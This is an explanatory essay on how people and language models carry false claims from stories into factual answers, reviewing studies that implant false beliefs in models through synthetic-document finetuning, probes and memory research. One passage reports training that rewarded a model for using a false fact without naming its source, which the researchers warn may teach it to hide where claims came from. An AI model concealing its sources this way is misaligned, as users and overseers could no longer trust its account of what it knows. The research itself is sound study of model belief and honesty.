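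On simple questions, the belief rate for these new facts rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The paper defines this rate as excluding answers that mention the prompt, but its appendix gives 0.54 for the 100-fact model without such answers, so the higher figures probably include some of them. The trained model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations with two objections. Its middle layers no longer produced more words about falsity for false facts than for true ones.

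The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the test easier, so Sutradhar and Roger also tried false claims from two public datasets. Excluding answers that named the prompt, the belief rate for these claims was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000. The model had learned a fairly general habit, but it needed many more training examples to apply it to claims written by other people.

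A further round of training rewarded the model for using the false fact without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate again, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it might only have taught the model to stop mentioning the source.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it went along with about 90% of the new facts, but no more than 20% of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the label. The experiments covered too few models to show whether size was the reason. They do show that how often a model presents a prompted claim as its own knowledge depends on its training, so any figure for premise leakage applies to a particular version of a particular model.

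Whether the markers confined the false facts depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At the rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model ignored the false facts when the markers were absent. At two higher rates, it went along with them even without the markers. Small differences in training can thus determine whether a model uses a claim only when its label is present.

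### Documents that treat a claim as true

For synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a claim was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model used this description to plan and write 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one claim at a time.

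They chose 24 false claims in four classes, ordered by how hard the model should find them to accept.

| Class | Example | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the original training text |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports of what actually happened |
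| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

To test *generality*, Slocum and colleagues gave the finetuned model tasks where a false claim was relevant but not mentioned. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing a commercial bakery's safety rules and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The finetuned model used most of the false claims in such tasks, but it used egregious ones less reliably. A model finetuned on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

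The robustness tests included telling the finetuned model that it had recently learned something false, asking it to find the error in a text, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Most claims survived all of these tests, and the finetuned models often tried to persuade the opposing model. The egregious claims were brittle. For example, the model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text. Something similar may happen to people in the story experiments when they have two answers in memory and give one or the other depending on the question.

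Longer reasoning didn't help much. Slocum and colleagues tested this on another model, Qwen3-32B, with six of the claims, varying the length of the written reasoning before the answer up to about 1,200 word fragments. None of their methods consistently lowered the belief rate, and the reasoning switched between accepting and rejecting the claim in at most about 10% of cases. They note that nobody had trained these models to question what they had learned, so a future model with that training might do better.

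The last test concerned *internal representation*. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the finetuned claims as true. For a harsher test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to find any consistent difference between truth and falsehood. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes relied partly on a signal linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have stored some implanted claims a little like suppositions. They also seem to have responded to the unusual number of words such as "surprising" in the generated documents, which is unrelated to disbelief.

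Across the 24 claims, the best predictor of success was how much probability the original model gave to the false answer. It accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Readers, too, rely more on plausible errors in stories than on implausible ones. But Fazio and colleagues found that stories misled people just as much about facts they knew as about facts they didn't. If existing knowledge protects models but not people, the human data would be a poor basis for predicting which errors a model will absorb. The evidence isn't strong enough to settle whether models and people differ in this way, because the claims in the model study varied in plausibility as well as in how well the model knew the truth.

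Llama also had far more exposure than the students did. The effect in Llama typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents to appear, each about 500 word fragments long, whereas a student in a story experiment might meet an error only once, in passing. The belief rates aren't quite comparable with quiz scores either, because Slocum and colleagues left out answers that their automatic judge found ambiguous, while the quizzes counted blanks as not repeating the error.

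### When the training text admits that it is false

None of those documents was labeled as fiction. Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing a novel in further experiments, where they changed the signals that might make a careful reader distrust a text.

The researchers first varied the apparent source of the claim. One set of documents attributed it to real, respected people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. These changes made no difference to how well models adopted the claim. Models adopted it somewhat less well on a few tests when everyday language replaced technical terms, though the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Human readers picked up fewer errors from a narrator who seemed unreliable, but the comparison is loose because the documents never described an invented institute as incompetent.

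Next, the researchers put a warning at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were untrue, and a third attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". All three reduced the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and identified the text as false, but training on it still changed their later answers.

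The result resembles Marsh and Fazio's finding that warning students about errors in stories didn't reduce their reliance on those errors. Someone could have used that experiment to correctly predict the model's behavior on plausible claims. That would be only a modest success, because the students had to apply the warning while reading and answering, whereas the finetuned model answered with no warning present.

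Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations in which a system prompt set out the false facts, stated that they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. After training on these conversations, the model no longer gave the false answers when the system prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful behavior.

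A more mundane explanation is that the model had the full description of the false world in its context window in every training conversation, so it could copy the claims from there instead of storing them in its weights. Copying probably doesn't explain everything, because the longer disclaimers also summarized the claims, and training on those documents still taught the model the plausible ones. The format also mattered, since the same sort of instruction to pretend, placed at the top of documents instead of conversations, weakened the claims without removing them all.

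These experiments don't settle whether a model would learn false claims from an ordinary novel. A novel is a document, which suggests that a "fiction" label alone might not stop a model from learning a plausible error. However, the test documents were mostly imitation news and reference works with a disclaimer attached, while a novel has dialogue, invented characters and a narrator throughout. Atlases in the training data would also contradict a novelist's mistake about the largest ocean.

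In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured the effect of training language models on false claims that compete with well-known facts. They paired each fact with a plausible wrong answer, such as "narcolepsy" for the inability to sleep. Many of the facts came from a collection of general knowledge questions that psychologists also use. They then trained four small Qwen2.5 models further on text about 52 of these items, and varied how much of the text asserted the wrong answer.

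When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the wrong answer 5% to 9% of the time. With half of it false, the figure was 27% to 33%, and with 90% or more it passed 55%. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones. If the proportions work similarly in full-scale training, an error in one novel that thousands of accurate texts contradict should have almost no effect. But Churina and colleagues trained models of at most 7 billion weights on only these items, and the false text wasn't fiction.

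### Learning about events that never happened

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn facts by using invented events, which have no true version to compete with. They had GPT-4o invent the events, including people and places, and write each one up as news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events and then tried to answer them without the documents. The researchers used only the questions it couldn't answer for their multiple-choice tests.

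Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of about 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models became better at answering questions about the invented events, which shows that they had learned more than the documents' exact wording. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement may have come from learning what such documents generally contain.

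Models learned least from structured lists that stated the facts baldly and more from varied documents that told the same events in different ways. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that a more diverse set of documents led models to apply a false claim more widely to related questions. A model may therefore learn a fact more easily from several retellings than from a list. This is relevant to fiction because popular stories attract summaries, reviews and discussion.

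The experiment still doesn't measure premise leakage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues deliberately avoided fantasy and science fiction, and wrote documents that look like real web pages. A model that later names an invented mayor has learned what the documents state, and had no evidence that the mayor doesn't exist. This is closer to a student filling a gap in her knowledge from a story than to one who knew about the Pacific but wrote "Atlantic". Unlike the model, though, both students knew they were reading a story.

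### Telling Hogwarts from Eton

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a model can tell real things from fictional ones, and whether training on false documents damages that ability. They asked Qwen3-8B whether a named thing was real or fictional, started its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

Sutradhar and Roger used two sets of 24 fictional names. One set contained names from famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, Darth Vader and Middle-earth. They made up the names in the other, such as the mineral orrenite and the city of Brennmark. They paired each name with a real thing of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and orrenite with olivine. The table shows the average probability of "real".

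| Model | Famous fiction | Made-up names | Real things paired with the made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.946 |
| Finetuned on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.063 | 0.343 | 0.963 |
| Finetuned on many facts, each placed in the prompt | 0.009 | 0.116 | 0.958 |

The original model made hardly any mistakes. After finetuning on documents about a single false fact, it still made few mistakes about famous fiction, but the probability of a mistake about made-up names rose to about a third, even though the documents weren't about orrenite or Brennmark. Training on confident accounts of something false seems to have made the models more likely to accept other things they had never encountered. Models that Sutradhar and Roger finetuned with each fact in the prompt showed less of this side effect, possibly because they had learned to associate the false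 content with the markers.

The original model's near-perfect score on Hogwarts probably reflects the enormous amount of text that discusses Hogwarts as fiction. No such text exists for a new short story, so a made-up town in one is more like Brennmark than Hogwarts. The low probability for Brennmark is more reassuring, but it comes from one small model answering without written reasoning, and nobody had shown it a story set there.

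A model could sort every name in both lists correctly and still give the wrong capital of Russia. Russia and St Petersburg are both real, and the story's only false claim is that St Petersburg is the capital.

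## How to put the two on one scale

In the story experiments, material from the stories leaked into students' answers on an open quiz by 27 to 36 percentage points, while models followed a false paragraph from 1% to 90% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because the students and the models started with different knowledge, read different amounts and answered different kinds of questions, and the testers scored them by different rules. Arithmetic can correct for some of these differences, but removing the rest would take a new experiment.

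### The leakage score

The *leakage score* is the rate of a specific false answer after a misleading story minus its rate after a neutral story. Suppose M is the share of answers that name St Petersburg as the capital of Russia after the St Petersburg story, and N is the share after a version that never names the capital. Then:

leakage score = M − N

M alone would mix leakage with guesses and old mistakes, but subtracting N limits how large the score can be when N is high. In the true-or-false experiment by Houghton and colleagues, N was 41.9%, so the score couldn't exceed 58.1 points. On their open quiz, where N was 4.6%, it could have reached 95.4. Dividing each score by its maximum gives about 39% for the true-or-false test and 33% for the quiz, which reverses their order. This division assumes that a story can only sway people who would otherwise have avoided the false answer, which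 is plausible but unproven. A tester should therefore publish M and N as well as the difference, so that readers can check whether a ranking holds under both calculations.

### Adjusting for what each side already knew

Even a correct leakage score can mislead if people have learned more or fewer of the facts than the model has. The figures in this example are invented, and each percentage is a leakage score.

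| | Facts known beforehand | Leakage on known facts | Leakage on unknown facts | Leakage overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 of 100 | 6% | 30% | 15.6% |
| Model | 95 of 100 | 7% | 30% | 8.15% |

People leak on 6% of the 60 facts they know and 30% of the 40 they don't, for a total of 15.6 answers (3.6 + 12). The model leaks on 7% of the 95 facts it knows and 30% of the five it doesn't, for a total of 8.15 (6.65 + 1.5). The model's leak rate is the same as people's on unknown facts and slightly higher on known ones. Its total is about half as large only because it knows more of the facts, and leaks are less common on known facts.

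The remedy is to calculate both totals for the same mix of known and unknown facts. If the model had known only 60 of the 100 facts and leaked at the same two rates, its total would be 16.2%, against 15.6% for people. If people had known 95, their total would be 7.2%, against the model's 8.15%. The model does slightly worse in both cases.

The invented human rates of 6% and 30% probably exaggerate the role of knowledge. Fazio and colleagues found that stories misled people about as much on facts they knew as on facts they didn't, and *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) describes the effect as robust even when an error contradicts a well-known fact. If so, the mix of facts would barely change the human total. It could still change the model's total a great deal, because Slocum and colleagues found that training implanted a false answer more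 easily if the original model already gave it some probability.

Another problem with the example is that the model's 30% on unknown facts is based on only five facts, so each fact counts for 20 percentage points. Questions suited to undergraduates are too easy to measure how a model fills gaps in its knowledge, so the tester has to add obscure ones.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020) offers a more general way to think about unequal tests in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, an essay on machine vision. The essay borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between *competence*, which is what a creature or machine knows, and *performance*, which is what it does on a given occasion. Factors unrelated to knowledge can impair performance. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they look longer at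 a puppet show in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall and merely have poor control of their hands.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was no longer a good explanation for the difference.

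Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines where possible. Some image-recognition programs label a cat as a dog after changes to the picture that people can't see. When researchers added a simulated retina to such programs, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also took it for a dog. The equivalent limit in a test of leakage is to remove the story from the model's context window before asking about Russia.

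Researchers can also do the reverse and test people under the machine's constraints. One program labeled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which no person would say unprompted. But the program could only choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the program more often than chance. Researchers testing for leakage could likewise let people keep the story in front of them, or have them choose between two ready-made endings, as GPT-3 did with the vegetarian cats.

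A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and machines. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops abruptly if the patch gets slightly smaller. A program's accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit the program, its accuracy dropped just as abruptly. For leakage, this suggests choosing errors that are equally common for people and the model after the neutral story, for instance errors that about 5% of people give and errors that appear in about 5% of the model's answers, so the two lists will differ. Firestone grants that needing different materials is itself a difference between people and machines, though he considers it a shallower one.

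He also describes a gap that none of these adjustments closes. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The shapes were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so a real difference in ability was the best remaining explanation.

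Firestone's examples come from image recognition in 2020 and earlier, but his reasoning also applies to language models. Its main limit here is that he wants to compare capacities, which may not matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. The context window is part of the product, so if a model leaks less because it can look back at the story, a test without the story would understate how well the product works. Equal limits suit a comparison meant to explain leakage, but a comparison of everyday error rates should let people and models work as they normally do.

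### One reading and 20 million word fragments

A student encountered an error in half a sentence, whereas Slocum and colleagues trained their model on about 20 million tokens supporting each claim.

The dose has two parts, repetition and variety. In a further test, Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but used fewer different documents, repeating each one more often. This made little difference for the more plausible claims, but for one egregious claim the belief rate fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000. So training a model to believe an absurd claim may take many apparently separate sources, while repetition may be enough for a plausible one. For people, rereading one novel is closer to repetition, and hearing the same error from friends, reviewers and a film adaptation is closer to variety.

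No single number of training documents equals one human reading, so it is better to compare two curves. One shows how leakage rises as people read a story once, twice or four times, and the other shows how it rises as a model trains on one, ten, a hundred or a thousand retellings. Some number of retellings will probably produce as much leakage as one human reading. That number would be useful for converting between the two scales, but it wouldn't show that the model is as prone to leakage as a person, since the tester would have found it by adding retellings until the leakage matched.

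### What counts as a false answer

Students answered each quiz question with a word or two or left it blank. Models usually write paragraphs, and another model grades the answers. The grading rules can change the result more than the story does.

For example, the two measures treat unanswered questions differently. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's training data ended, the finetuned model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%. They excluded these refusals when calculating belief rates, while the students' scores count blanks in the total. If, say, 80% of the finetuned model's answers were false, its belief rate would be 80% without the refusals but 64% with them.

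Another example is credit for naming a source. When the unmodified model that Sutradhar and Roger tested went along with a false fact in the prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Their rule excludes such answers, so the model's belief rate was close to zero. A rule that ignored sources would have given a higher rate. Their grader also reads the model's written reasoning, and it excludes an answer if only the reasoning mentions the prompt. An examiner can't read a student's thoughts, and the student may well have thought "that was in the story" before writing "Atlantic".

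The grader must also separate mentioning a claim from asserting it. Finetuning on a narrow subject makes a model bring up that subject. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false history of the drug Relyvrio, it could cite the drug when asked in general terms how the US regulator evaluates drugs for rare diseases. When they asked their finetuned models to name a true claim from recent training, the models mentioned the implanted one about as often as when asked for a false claim. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training reduced these unwanted mentions. A model trained on the neutral story is a further check, because it should mention Russia just as often without calling St Petersburg the capital.

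The wording of a leakage question should also make clear that it is about the real world. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that answers can vary because the evidence is ambiguous or because people understand the task differently, and that a tester should know which. They gave 117 people questions from nine existing tests for AI models. On one test, "fantasy reasoning", which describes situations that break the ordinary rules of the world, people agreed with the official answers only 73% of the time and often reported low confidence. Some of them may have been unsure which rules applied. A tester should therefore include the phrase "in the real world" and check with a few people that they read the question as intended. The question is also worth asking without that phrase, because users ask it that way, but the tester should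 report those answers separately.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand readers

A human leakage rate averages over different people, while a model's rate often averages over repeated runs of the same model, which can differ because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the text, pictures or videos from 258 experiments on human commonsense reasoning and ran each model ten times on every question. The repeated answers varied very little, so to compare the spread of opinion, the researchers had to ask the models to state how answers would be distributed.

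A thousand runs on 24 questions give narrow error bars for one model's performance on those questions, but little information about its performance on others. Reducing that uncertainty requires more facts and more stories. Ying and colleagues recommend collecting about as many samples from the model as there are human participants, which makes the two distributions easier to compare. The model's samples still aren't independent, however, and Ying and colleagues note that one person's errors tend to resemble each other more than different people's errors do.

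The same average can also come from different patterns. A human rate of 30% might mean that most readers repeat a few errors, or that three readers in ten repeat nearly all of them. A model's rate of 30% might mean that it gets the same 30% of facts wrong on every run, in which case a user who asks again will get the same wrong answer. Testers should publish the results for each fact and each reader along with the average.

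### Matching the conditions

A model can encounter a story in the prompt, in an earlier session or in training, and each case can be compared with the most similar condition for human readers. Carrying a story over from an earlier session requires a *memory store*, a file of notes or past conversations that the software keeps between sessions. When the user asks a new question, the software searches this file and copies what seems relevant into the context window.

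| Where the model meets the story | Nearest human condition | What the pairing controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Answering with the story still open on the desk | Both can check the text, and neither has to remember it | People skim and tire, and may not look back |
| In an earlier session, kept in a memory store | Answering minutes or days later, without the story | Neither starts with the full text in view | The store may return the exact words, or a note that omits the fact that they came from a story |
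| In training | Answering long after reading, with no reminder of the story | Neither can consult the text, and each has other knowledge that competes with it | Dose, variety, and whether either side registered the text as fiction |

The usual comparison is between a model with the story in its prompt and students who took a quiz five minutes after the story was taken away. These conditions belong in different rows of the table. If the model carries fewer of the story's fictional claims into its factual answers, its advantage may come entirely from having the text in view. If it carries over more, the result is stronger evidence against the model, because it could still see the text labeled as a story and the students couldn't.

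The memory-store pairing looks the most natural, but its results depend heavily on the software. One program might save the whole story with its title, while another might save only "Russia: capital is St Petersburg". The same model could then treat the story's claim as fact with one program and not with the other. A tester should save the exact text that the software returned to the context window. Experiments on people can't produce an equivalent record of what a student remembered.

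The fairest human condition to compare with training would be a novel read years ago, but experimenters can't control that, so a week's delay is a practical substitute. Real cases can also combine the rows, as when a user pastes in a chapter of a famous novel that was already in the training data. The effects needn't be additive. When Slocum and colleagues gave finetuned models a prompt supporting the false claim they had been trained on, belief rose slightly for some kinds of claims but fell considerably for the egregious ones.

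### Collecting the human half properly

Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that when comparing machines with humans, critics think a lot about reasons to doubt the artificial system and very little about how researchers select and score "the purported human equivalent".

Ying and colleagues found that, across nine tests, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would produce. A model that matched this answer key perfectly would have been quite unlike people. Ying and colleagues first recommend measuring actual humans, in samples large enough for the results to replicate. They also recommend recording each person's confidence separately from the answer. In a leakage quiz, confidence ratings would help distinguish a reader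 who believes the answer is the Atlantic from one who guessed it because it was the last ocean she had seen mentioned.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers the basic description of the participants and the test. Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should also explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. That rule is sensible for anyone who claims that people make the same mistake as models but gives no number for people.

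A newer difficulty is that the human participants may use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments on how access to AI affects people, notes that many capability thresholds (levels of ability that a developer or regulator treats as significant) don't specify whether the human baseline is AI-assisted. Someone taking a general knowledge quiz at home could ask a chatbot which ocean is the largest, which would lower the human leakage score and make it partly a measurement of the chatbot. Testing people in a supervised room avoids this problem. Online, the experimenter can at least forbid outside help, time the answers and ask participants afterwards whether they had any help.

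### A matched experiment

A research group could compare people and language models fairly with existing methods. It would need new stories, because the published ones and the papers describing their errors may be in a model's training data. Sixty short stories with 12 facts each would provide 720 facts. Half should be familiar and half obscure enough that the model often gets them wrong. The experimenters would write an accurate, a neutral and a misleading version of each fact and rotate the versions across readers, as in the earlier studies.

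Two weeks before reading, each person answers questions about the facts in their stories, hidden among other questions. The model answers the same questions in several wordings, with no story present. The answers show which facts each person already knows and which the model knows.

People and models should then receive the same materials. Wu and colleagues specified each experiment in a single machine-readable file. Software turned that file into a web page for people and a prompt for models, with matching instructions, questions and answer options. An AI agent drafted the file, and a researcher compared the resulting page with the original experiment and sent back corrections. The process took about an hour per experiment on average, so time is not a major obstacle.

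Three groups of about 300 people each take part, and each person reads two stories. One group keeps the stories open during the quiz, another does five minutes of puzzles before it, and the third takes its first quiz a week later. The model gets the stories in the prompt, in a memory store or in training. For training, three copies of the model are enough at each dose, because each copy can train on one rotation of the versions, mixed with ordinary text.

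People and models answer in a few words and may leave a blank. They answer questions about the real world first, then questions about what the stories claimed. The second set measures reverse intrusion and shows whether the reader took in the error. Graders don't know which answers came from people, and they count blanks and refusals in the total. The main result is the leakage score, reported separately for known and unknown facts, then for a mix of the two that is the same for people and models.

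The experiment could detect a difference of ten points or more, but anything much smaller should be reported as undecided. By a standard calculation, telling a rate of 22% from one of 32% takes about 300 independent answers on each side, for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 6% from 7%, the gap on known facts in the invented example, takes about 9,500. Each person sees eight misleading facts and might know five of them, so the experiment would need about 1,900 readers, and thousands of additional facts for the model. Subtracting the neutral rate increases all these sample sizes.

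The comparison should also test predictions that the researchers write down in advance. Two can come from *Learning errors from fiction*, which found that warning students about errors didn't reduce their reliance on the stories. In another test, where every student had been warned, simplifying the text from a twelfth-grade to a sixth-grade reading level didn't reduce it either, although easier reading should have left students more attention for spotting errors. If models resemble people in these respects, neither a warning nor simpler text will make them rely less on the stories.

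The condition with the story in view is the one to run first, because it needs no finetuning and no second session. It would also show how often people give a story's false answer when they can still look at the story, which the quiz experiments behind the 27-to-36-point range never measured.

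## Source memory and episodic context

Students in the story experiments took the quiz from memory. Remembering a claim but forgetting that it came from a story explains only part of their errors. A language model either still has the story in its context window or has no record of reading it, so this explanation has to be tested separately for each case.

### How people work out where a memory came from

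Psychologists call the process of working out where remembered information came from *source monitoring*. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a theory of this process that covers mistaken eyewitnesses, unconscious plagiarism and the "incorporation of fiction into fact". *Source monitoring and memory distortion* (Johnson, 1997) also lists confusing fiction with fact among the errors that arise when people misidentify a source.

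The theory holds that people infer a memory's source from its features, such as sights, sounds, places, feelings and the thoughts they had at the time, because memories usually carry no label naming their source. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a person who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures, and so might attribute it to the radio rather than television.

Suppose a reader of the St Petersburg story later thinks of St Petersburg as the capital of Russia. If she also recalls which character said so, or the room where she was reading, she will probably conclude that the idea came from the story. Without such details, she has little reason to. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, explain that people expect the memory of an event to include details such as who, where and when, and may attribute a memory without them to general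 knowledge. The reader may then feel that she has always known the claim.

People usually make these judgments quickly, but they can also check them more slowly. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may then recall that Frank was out of town that day. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people usually check this way when a mistake would have serious consequences. A mistake on a quiz in a psychology laboratory has few consequences, so most readers probably don't.

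The same process produces both right and wrong answers about where a memory came from. People are more likely to make errors if they were distracted while taking in the information, have little time to decide, or must choose between similar sources. A story and a textbook are both printed text, so they are easier to confuse than a dream and a phone call.

If this is how leakage happens, readers should often be unaware that a false answer came from the story, and they should tend to think they already knew it. People with poor source memory should also repeat more of a story's errors. The story experiments clearly support only the prediction that readers tend to think they already knew the answer.

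### What readers thought about their own answers

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh and colleagues also examined where readers thought their answers had come from. Readers knew they were using information from the stories, but reading a claim in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave without reading the story.

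A reader who says she always thought the Atlantic was the largest ocean is usually wrong about her own past. She can believe both that the story mentioned the Atlantic and that she already knew the answer. She remembers the story as a source but wrongly adds her own prior knowledge as a second one, probably because an answer she read a few minutes ago comes to mind easily and she takes that ease as a sign of old knowledge. Johnson and colleagues' theory covers misattributed familiarity, so the finding fits it. The finding doesn't fit the simple version of the theory, in which people repeat errors because they have forgotten the story.

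This awareness also makes people look more like those language models that name the prompt as the source of a false claim.

*Fact learning* found that answers from stories shifted from "remembered" towards "just known" over two days. The shift was significantly greater for correct facts than for misleading ones, so the errors stayed more closely tied to the memory of reading. Perhaps a true fact soon merges with other things the reader knows, while an error has less to merge with. Studies of how fast readers lose track of where false claims came from therefore need to test false claims, because true ones would exaggerate the loss.

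Children provide a more direct test, because memory for sources improves with age. If forgetting the source caused the errors, younger children should make more of them. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, found that schoolchildren of all ages benefited from correct facts in stories, but older children picked up more of the errors, even though they were better at remembering the source.

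### Weaker episodic memory and fewer errors

*Episodic memory* is memory of a particular event, including its time, place and circumstances. *Semantic memory* is general knowledge, such as that Moscow is the capital of Russia, and people usually can't trace it to a particular occasion. In a 2005 study, Marsh and colleagues compared healthy younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. The participants listened to and read stories with correct and incorrect facts, then took a general knowledge test.

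Johnson and Mitchell report that older adults have more trouble with source monitoring than college-aged adults, and that the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease usually damages early, binds the features of an event together. If people repeat errors because they lose track of the source, older adults should repeat more of them, and people with dementia should repeat the most.

The results showed the opposite. Healthy older adults picked up errors from the stories, but the effect was smaller than in younger adults. The stories had less effect on people with dementia, and affected them most when they were reminded that the stories might provide the answers. Yet hearing the correct version of a fairly well-known fact helped all the groups.

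Correct and incorrect facts in stories may rely on different kinds of memory. Hearing that Moscow is the capital of Russia makes a fact already in semantic memory easier to retrieve, and this can work even if the person forgets the story. Most people haven't stored St Petersburg as the capital in semantic memory, so they need some memory of the story to give that answer. Marsh and colleagues conclude that the benefits of the stories depended on activating existing knowledge, while the errors they caused depended more on episodic memory.

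So a reader has to do two things before an error leaks. She must retain the claim, and she must then use it as an answer about the real world. If R is the share of a story's errors that readers retain, and U is the share of those that they use as facts, then:

leakage rate = R × U

Weak episodic memory lowers R, the share of a story's errors that readers retain. If it also blurs the source of those errors, it raises U, the share of retained errors that readers use. Suppose, with invented figures, that younger readers retain 60% of the errors and use 60% of those, so they repeat 36% of the total. Older readers who retain 35% and use 80% of those repeat only 28%. The older readers look more resistant even though they are worse at separating fiction from fact. A tester can estimate R by asking readers what the story claimed, then estimate U by dividing the share of errors they repeat by R.

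Dementia also affects attention, language and the ability to follow a task, so the study doesn't isolate episodic memory. However, the results from children suggest that episodic memory plays a role too. The effect of the reminder suggests that people must also think of the story as a source of answers. Some younger adults may do this deliberately, which would help explain why they knew they were using the stories.

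### Remembering the source and still being misled

A reader with a perfect memory for sources could still be misled by a novel, because novels also contain true statements. Gander points out in *Four reasons why source monitoring cannot explain how people handle fictional information* that a single source can convey both fictional and nonfictional information, so identifying the source doesn't settle whether a claim is fictional. A reader may remember which character called St Petersburg the capital of Russia and still believe it, assuming that the author had checked.

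*Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical framework that Gander also worked on, defines fictional information as information that the person remembering it believes to be decoupled from the real world. "Decoupled" means that no one is intended to check the information against reality. Nearly every reader understands Harry Potter's school this way. But when a realistic story describes the Atlantic in passing as the largest ocean, a reader probably takes this as part of the real-world background. She is mistaken about what the author invented, though her memory may be working perfectly.

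Gander also argues that people apply fictional information to the real world even when they realize it is fictional, whereas they normally revise a belief when they learn it came from an unreliable source. He cites the 2003 experiments by Marsh and colleagues as evidence. But the readers in those experiments knew only that their answers came from the stories, which also contained correct facts. They may never have thought the particular claims were fictional, so the experiments support Gander's point about mixed sources better than his claim that people knowingly rely on fiction.

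*Memory of Fictional Information* adds two safeguards to source monitoring. People can reason about the content of a memory, so someone who remembers a dragon can tell it didn't come from the news. They can also associate a thing directly with the idea of fiction. Adults know that Santa Claus is fictional without needing to remember where they first heard of him, even though a man who looks like him could exist. The paper proposes that this association forms when a person takes in the information, and that people treat information as factual by default if the association is weak or missing.

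These additional safeguards give little protection against the error in the St Petersburg story. St Petersburg was once Russia's capital, so the claim that it still is sounds plausible, and reasoning about the content won't expose the error. A reader who took the claim as real-world background would never have associated it with fiction. Source monitoring can help a reader identify the story as the source, but not determine which of its claims are true.

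The features of a memory may not help people much either in telling whether it came from fact or fiction. *Memory of Fictional Information* cites experiments in which people read similar stories labeled as fact or fiction. Their memories showed almost no difference in clarity, visual detail or the viewpoint from which they pictured events.

Researchers could test the direct association, as the framework suggests, by teaching people new facts and fictions from several sources, then asking them for the source and fictional status of each item. If people store the status directly, their accuracy on the two questions should be unrelated. If they work it out from the source, those who forget the source should often get the status wrong too. This test remains for future research, so the association is still a hypothesis.

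### What takes the place of source memory in a model

A model with the story in its context window doesn't need to remember the source, because the title, the narrator and the user's request for a story are still there alongside the false claim. If the model answers "St Petersburg", forgetting the source can't be the reason.

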